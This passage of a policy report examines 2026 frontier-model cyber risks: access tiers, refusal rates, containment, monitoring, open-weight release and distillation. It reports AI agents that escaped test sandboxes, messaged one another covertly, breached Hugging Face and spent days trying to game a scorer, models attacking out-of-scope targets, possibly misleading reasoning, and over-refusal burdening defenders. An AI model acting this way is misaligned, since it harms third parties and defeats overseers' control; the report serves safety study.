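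OpenAI rated both models in the August version of Daybreak, Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, as High in cyber capability. It credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker more control of a machine. The model also found two flaws in Chrome's V8 that an attacker could use together. But it scored below Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

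The finding that Astra was Critical led to tighter access terms. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the version OpenAI began releasing in September reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work first, then extend it through Daybreak Blue. It also said it was reporting the two zero-days Astra had found in V8 to the software's maintainers.

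At first, only a limited group of companies in Daybreak could use Astra, even for ordinary use. Paying ChatGPT subscribers complained about the wait, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

In November, OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. But Astra keeps its standard safeguards in Blue and refuses less only in Red, according to a version of OpenAI's onboarding guide that also covers that month's GPT-6.2 models. The weaker GPT-6 Sol still refuses less in either tier. Defenders who want fewer refusals from Astra now have to pass the stricter check for Red.

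On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research on security flaws, and rated it Critical too. At first, only selected Red customers could use it, and the rest were due to get access over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

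OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, CNA reports. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers and proposed patches. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws.

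OpenAI also supported the release with a propensity result. When a vetted tester gives a model permission to attack one system, the model should not attack another. To test this, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a hard task alongside easy targets that were off limits. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its safety instructions, it observed no violations.

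OpenAI based the test on the attack on Hugging Face, and the model's training included a simulation of the same incident. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

It is also unclear how much more skilled GPT-6 Cyber is than Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, Red customers mainly gain permission to do more than the public version of Astra allows.

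### Vetted access in biology

Like cyber tiers, biological tiers apply a filter to everyone except approved researchers, but the biological filter can be much narrower. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless questions when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a model gets a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked questions are harmless. Many of them will come from the same people, such as virologists and vaccine researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter looks for. Exempting a few thousand such people could remove many of these errors without loosening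 the filter for anyone else.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry as well as in cyber, so a researcher can't necessarily avoid the restrictions by choosing a cheaper model. OpenAI also limits its life-sciences model to approved users, much as it does with its cyber models.

A mistake in vetting is more serious in biology than in hacking. If a Red customer leaks an exploit, the software's maker can patch the flaw, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to produce than a software update. The benefits of vetted access also arrive more slowly in biology, since a software flaw might be fixed within days of being found, while a drug takes years to develop. Both differences favour fewer exemptions for biology. But a biology researcher's standing is easier to check, because universities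 and hospitals often have committees that review dangerous laboratory work. A developer could ask for such a committee's approval, whereas freelance security researchers have no equivalent body to vouch for them.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Safeguard tests help determine how many people each access tier can include. If the protections on the public version hold up in testing, a developer can release the model to everyone and reserve only the blocked abilities for vetted users. If they don't, it has to limit the whole model to a small group. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

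Among other supporting figures, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusal rates alone can't show that a public release is safe.

This comparison probably exaggerates Astra's lead over Sol in ordinary use. OpenAI describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, including cyber prompts, that it built by having other AI models attack earlier GPT models. If the 91.5% comes from that set, as seems likely, Sol did badly partly because the prompts were designed to work against models like it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

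The rate also doesn't account for repeated attempts. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a prompt that has failed may keep failing, while an attacker can also learn from each refusal. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

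OpenAI tested the model without the filters it uses in the public service. If, for illustration, those filters stopped 95% of harmful answers, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 8.5% to about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 8%. An attacker might also lose the account before the twentieth attempt.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how often a model blocks legitimate users, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall than earlier models, but the company expected the cyber safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Outsiders would need to know what share of legitimate security requests Astra blocks to judge whether the public tier allows the right range of uses.

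The 91.5% also does not apply to the higher tiers, where OpenAI has deliberately reduced refusals. Safety there depends on vetting, account security and monitoring, which need a different test. OpenAI could hire a team to apply to Red under a false identity, or to take over an approved account, and report how far it got.

### The dispute over restricting defenders

The best argument for wider access is that restrictions limit only the people who follow them. Attackers can avoid the restrictions by using an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed, and they need to find only one unpatched flaw. Defenders have to find every serious flaw first, and refusals or waits for approval can slow them down. Some security researchers have made this complaint about Daybreak Blue, according to the TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted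 new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from frontier models generally.

Some evidence suggests that the delay matters. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber solved some problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published this customer testimonial, so it isn't neutral, but it is consistent with the number of flaws these models have found. If open-weight models can do what a filter blocks, the filter mainly hinders defenders, but if Astra is well ahead of them, the filter denies attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere.

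Critics can also argue that vetting favours large firms. Glasswing started with some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic doesn't admit individuals to its Red Team tier, and a review for that tier may take a few weeks, compared with a few days for Defense Access. Requirements such as registered network addresses are harder for a two-person consultancy to meet than for a bank.

Developers can protect many people who never applied for access by helping a few companies fix widely used software. Anthropic says that for most of the partners it added in June, an attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It has also launched free scans for open-source projects, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures do less for a small hospital whose weakness is its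 own badly configured network. The hospital may qualify for Defense Access, but it still needs someone who can use it.

The best argument for restriction is that wide access helps attackers immediately but helps defenders only after they have finished patching. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that these abilities can help defenders, but without safeguards they "could also make attackers more effective". Limiting a model to vetted organisations gives them a chance to fix the flaws it finds before others find them. If everyone can use the model, an attacker can run the same search on the same software and exploit whatever remains unpatched.

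The Glasswing figures support this argument because they suggest that fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Participants released about 9,300 patches in six months. Even if every patch had fixed a separate severe flaw, about 23,700 of the 33,000 severe flaws would remain, and fixing them at the same rate would take another 15 months. Giving more people the ability to find flaws would add to the number waiting to be fixed.

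The same figures are also a reason not to rely on restriction for long. Anthropic warned in June that similar models could become widely available within six to twelve months, including to malicious actors. If that forecast is right, attackers will have comparable tools by mid-2027 at the latest, but at the current rate defenders would still be working through the list in early 2028. The head start is valuable only if defenders use it to patch faster, and they need help confirming flaws and writing and testing fixes to do that.

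Neither side has evidence showing how many attacks were prevented by early access or by the restrictions. The published counts come from the companies that sell the models, and they don't compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that didn't.

The case for restriction is strongest for attacks on other people's systems, where a filter can't check whether the user has permission and a mistake could shut down a power grid. The case is much weaker for confirming and fixing flaws in software that the user maintains. Maintainers can easily prove that they control a code repository by adding a file the AI developer specifies, which would take a small project minutes.

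## Containing models during development and testing

The filters, access tiers and vetting that protect a released model only take effect when a customer sends a request. Heron, the hypothetical model that is very good at writing exploits, could attack a computer long before then. Developers train such models by letting them run code, and they measure hacking ability by switching off the filters and pushing the model to break into computer systems. A model in development therefore often has the fewest safeguards when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

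Some dangerous models are never released to customers. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that drove the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards throughout development, regardless of release plans, only for models that reach the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was rated High, the level below Critical.

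### Deciding what a model can reach

Capability and propensity results answer different parts of the same question, which is how often a model will get out of its test environment:

expected escapes = number of runs × share of runs in which the model tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose Heron's developer runs 50,000 tests, Heron tries to escape in 0.2% of them, and 1% of its attempts succeed. The developer should expect one escape. If the next version is better at hacking and 20% of its attempts succeed, the developer should expect 20 escapes, even though the model tries no more often. Each escape could also do more damage.

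The developer can limit the damage a model could do by restricting its network access, tools and credentials. Network access determines which systems the model can contact, and tools determine what it can do to them. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, may let it in without any hacking, so even a model that is bad at hacking can do a lot of harm with an administrator's key. A model that is good at hacking, and whose conduct is poor or unknown, should get only the network access, tools and credentials its task needs. If its conduct has been good, the developer might add a few approved destinations and temporary credentials, and monitor how it uses them.

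OpenAI now varies these limits by stage. During training and testing, when it has the least evidence that a model behaves well, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behavior, so the propensity results matter more.

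### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Each agent (a copy of a model working with tools) ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, exchanged messages without permission and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

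According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found the activity through an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

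Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not realise that agents had been communicating.

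*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they had a method for cheating on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform the check they were trying to pass.

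OpenAI also traced the behaviour to the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, had made the behaviour worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings, and did so more often as training went on.

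The agents also influenced one another. One stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others refused to take part. A propensity test that runs one agent at a time would miss this influence. The formula above also understates the risk if agents can share what they find, because one agent's success can let hundreds of others out.

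OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a good reason not to skip monitoring because a model's estimated capability is low.

OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and three people spent a total of six days at its offices. Most public information about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

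OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the rules for outside test sites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside testing organisation had mistakenly left internet access open, and nobody had noticed, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

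Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concluded that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also found two probable faults in the models' conduct. They were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task, and they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. The test setup made the second fault more likely because Claude was told that it had no internet access and, in one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

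*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta had a similar breach, also after an outside tester's mistake. Outside testers also get models with reduced safeguards, so a developer's containment is no stronger than theirs. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such pre-release models to commit to a set of rules.

| Rule | Weakness it addresses |
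|---|---|
| No internet access by default, only a connection to the model's own service. The tester verifies this before every evaluation. | An open connection that nobody notices |
| Access keys stay outside the test environment. | A model that finds keys and uses them |
| The model first tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. | Flaws in the sandbox |
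| The tester confirms that each task has a solution. | Models that look for forbidden routes when a task is impossible |
| The prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. | False claims that lead a model to treat real systems as simulated |
| A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. | Harm that continues until someone reads the logs |

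Some evaluations require internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. For such tests, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models until the rules were in place, and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts.

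### Two tests of Astra

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation of the July incident, with off-limits targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cited this result when it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

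The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. In the institute's simulations, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

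| | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Trying to reach an off-limits target | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target |
| Setting | Simulated ExploitGym tasks | Simulated supply-chain attack |
| Safeguards | Did not block the model | Cyber filters off |
| Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order, but their results could still be consistent. A model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, and Astra is the much better hacker, so it could attempt fewer attacks than Sol and still complete more. For example, if Sol tried in 40% of the institute's runs and succeeded in about one attempt in six, it would complete an attack in roughly 6.5% of runs. If Astra tried in 35% and succeeded in five attempts out of six, it would complete one in about 29%.

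Ability can't explain the gap between 0% and 29.2%, however, because Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of the institute's runs. The different situations could explain it. Since July, OpenAI had been training its models against the kinds of behaviour behind the incident it simulated, so Astra's score, like GPT-6 Cyber's, is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in unfamiliar situations. The instructions may also have differed, and OpenAI mainly claims that Astra respects explicitly stated restrictions.

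OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's public products. A reduction of that size would bring 56% down to about 0.5%. The lower figure is more relevant to customers, but developers test for hacking ability with the safeguards off, so they should plan containment around the higher figures, including the institute's 29.2%.

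### Pauses and new controls

The July incident and the Critical finding for Astra led OpenAI to slow its work. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. From 7 August it also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

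The new requirements for Astra included isolated test sites, restricted networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. Weight encryption usually guards against theft, but it also helps with containment, because a model that gains control of a research cluster might be able to reach stored copies of its own weights or another model's.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model in training used a weakness in the network filtering to query an outside chatbot. It tried to identify a person mentioned in a blog but failed. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable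 models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, and models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new setup. Given source code and hints from researchers, the models found ways out of the virtual machines and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for unauthorised communication. OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not explained which safeguards would be sufficient.

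This isolation is weaker than the air gap that RAND reserves for SL5, because the clusters still have the connections they need to operate. It may also produce worse models, since stored pages can't fully prepare a model for live websites.

Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past these barriers. Lightweight detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI reviewers, which read the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

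OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. If that inference took up 30% of a developer's compute, for example, monitoring would add the equivalent of 6% of the total.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors and found that they would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had improved the monitors with that incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack. The faster detection in September is better evidence because it happened in a real case.

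Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning is honest. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra can usually control how it writes its reasoning, so it might be able to write misleading reasoning. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, partly to fix this accidental training, and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

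OpenAI now requires a safety review before it uses a model internally or releases it. It also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though full safety cases are still a goal.

These standards can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Keeping it from customers does not reduce the risk inside OpenAI, where the model still needs containment whenever someone runs it.

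Such delays set a developer back if its competitors carry on. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents.

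### What a clean result can justify

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron would overstep its limits in real use. Suppose also that a well-behaved model always passes the propensity test, and a badly behaved one passes half the time because it recognises the test. If Heron passes, the chance that it is badly behaved falls from 20% to about 11%. If a badly behaved model would pass 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

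Repeating a test helps little if the model detects it every time. Even when the model doesn't detect the test, rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 300 runs, a developer can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 500 attempts in 50,000 runs.

In Anthropic's breaches, by contrast, the company's models may have acted more recklessly because they thought the systems around them were simulated. A developer therefore can't make a model safe by convincing it that nothing is real, and a realistic test may need real consequences, which containment is supposed to prevent.

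A clean result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. GPT-6.1 Astra also did not match Astra's perfect score. Developers need to repeat propensity tests during training and for each new version.

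Clean results are still useful for comparing models. If other evidence agrees, a developer can reasonably prefer a model with no violations to one that pursued forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and give it somewhat more access for supervised work. A clean result can't justify turning off monitoring, connecting a training cluster to the internet or granting permanent administrator credentials, because those decisions are safe only if the model also behaves well in untested situations.

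Evidence from real work partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the causes of the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic is rerunning its models with selected details of the environment changed and examining their internal activity to find out whether they knew that the systems they attacked were real. If such methods can distinguish a model that respects its limits from one that has merely recognised the test, developers will have a better reason to relax containment.

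## Published weights and copying through a model's outputs

Filters, access tiers and containment all require the developer to run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these controls. If the developer keeps the weights secret, customers can still copy part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers.

### Judging a release by the worst case

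A developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, although it can close a customer's account within minutes. If it later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model at any time but can't close a published one. A developer that is unsure whether to publish therefore has a good reason to wait.

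Developers also can't control who gets a model once it is published. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of possible misusers, ranging from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, which keeps most people from modifying them. But one capable team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else. The developer therefore learns little about the risk by testing the model with its refusals intact, and has to find out what a skilled team could turn it into.

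Refusals are as easy to train out of published weights as out of stolen ones. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples also defeated leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But an attacker can still give the model the missing information through a search tool. Filtering would probably also do little to limit a model's hacking ability, because hacking uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

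### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before it published their weights in August 2025. It retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

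They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. The retrained model did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that even a hostile expert team would not bring gpt-oss to the High level. They also compared it with other open-weight models to see what it would add to what anyone could already download. They found that it might slightly increase the biological ability available but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

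The test is fairly convincing because OpenAI acted as the attacker, and few real attackers have its training methods or expertise. But the weights will remain available for years, and someone with better methods may get more capability out of them than OpenAI could in 2025. The result was reassuring only because gpt-oss was much less capable than the best models. The same test on a model like Astra would presumably have been a strong argument against publishing its weights.

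### A lower threshold for published weights

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues (November 2026) together with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They argue that a model with published weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer's filters, vetting and monitoring no longer reduce the risk.

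Suppose the repaired filters and account checks on Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and its developer considers the remaining 5% acceptable. If the developer publishes the weights, all the attempts get through and the expected harm is 20 times greater, even if no new attackers appear. To keep the harm at the accepted level, the developer could publish only a model whose misuse does a twentieth of the damage. If the filters had stopped only half the attempts, the factor would be two. The better the closed service is protected, the lower the threshold for published weights should therefore be, and a developer with poor filters can't claim that its service is much safer than publication.

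Tse and colleagues also count the benefits of publishing a model's weights. Defenders can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims. The framework compares society's capacity to withstand harm with what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it. If that capacity improves, for example because DNA suppliers screen more orders, the threshold can rise.

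The result is one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. Staging gives defenders a head start, but publishing the weights at the end is still irreversible.

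A company that publishes its models has endorsed a stricter threshold for doing so, which is encouraging. But the framework gives no figure for how much stricter the threshold should be. Developers are to make a "holistic judgment", and the framework allows them to reach different conclusions about the same model. In its present form, it would let a determined developer publish almost any model.

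After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people control most of the remaining safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to add their own filters, rate limits and human oversight, and to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is unaltered, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. This advice protects honest users, but an attacker will ignore it.

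### Small steps and a moving baseline

The usual argument for publishing weights is that the marginal risk is small, and developers also apply this argument to theft. If attackers can already download a similar model, withholding another one hardly affects them, but it does affect researchers, small companies and hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside service. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models, with the most intensive testing for models that exceed them.

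Marginal risk is better measured against what attackers can already use, which is existing open-weight models plus whatever gets past the filters on closed ones. A closed model's full ability is a poor baseline. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, so an open-weight model that only equalled Astra's ability would still give attackers a great deal they can't get now, because they could remove the open-weight model's refusals.

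Small increases in ability can add up even with the right baseline, as they can when developers apply the argument to theft. If each newly published model is up to 10% better at hacking than the best open-weight model before it, the ability available to attackers can more than double after eight releases. The slight increase in biological ability that OpenAI accepted with gpt-oss could be one of these small increases.

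A fixed baseline, like those in the companies' thresholds, would show the total increase. But under it the ninth developer would have to hold back a model only 10% better than one already available, which would prevent little harm on its own. The fixed baseline is better for judging whether the total increase is too large, though the marginal comparison is reasonable for a single release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, but no single developer can control it because other companies make most of the releases.

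### How long a restriction lasts

If open-weight models eventually catch up with a closed model, restricting that model only delays access to its capabilities. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, open-weight models with that lag can complete tasks 30–50% as long as the best closed models can.

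A restriction on a new closed model would then keep its hacking abilities from most attackers for roughly four to seven months. That period starts when the closed model reaches the frontier, so a developer that spends two months vetting defenders leaves them only two to five months to use it. At the rate Project Glasswing's participants released patches, four to seven months would be enough to fix only 19–33% of the severe flaws they had found, even if each patch fixed a different flaw.

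This is still a useful head start, especially if defenders fix the most widely used software first. But the estimate covers only two models at one moment. The lag could grow if a closed model improves sharply, or shrink if developers of open-weight models learn directly from closed ones.

### Distillation

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending a large number of prompts to that model, the teacher, and training another model, the student, on the answers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, the developer can choose prompts that target particular skills. Many companies use distillation legitimately. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers copying that often breaks the teacher's terms of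 use. How much the student learns depends partly on how many answers the developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training.

Strong weight security doesn't stop distillation, because the copier works from the answers the developer sells and never needs the weights. The outbound data limits described in the section on security levels don't help either. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens of text, 150 million exchanges come to about 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than Heron's weights. That text would leave through the same connection as every other customer's answers, so a developer could block it with an outbound limit only by shutting down most of its service.

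The student doesn't inherit the teacher's filters or monitoring, and it may learn dangerous skills from harmless answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. If the developer of the student then publishes the student's weights, an ability that the original developer restricted to vetted users may become available to everyone.

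### The 2026 campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given totals for five.

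| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so they understate how intense the shorter campaigns were. DeepSeek's campaign averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, about half as many as Alibaba's.

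Z.AI's campaign is the most relevant to access controls. Before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way. Anthropic says that Z.AI's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. If this is right, Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework for responsible publication, was also copying restricted abilities into a model whose weights it would publish.

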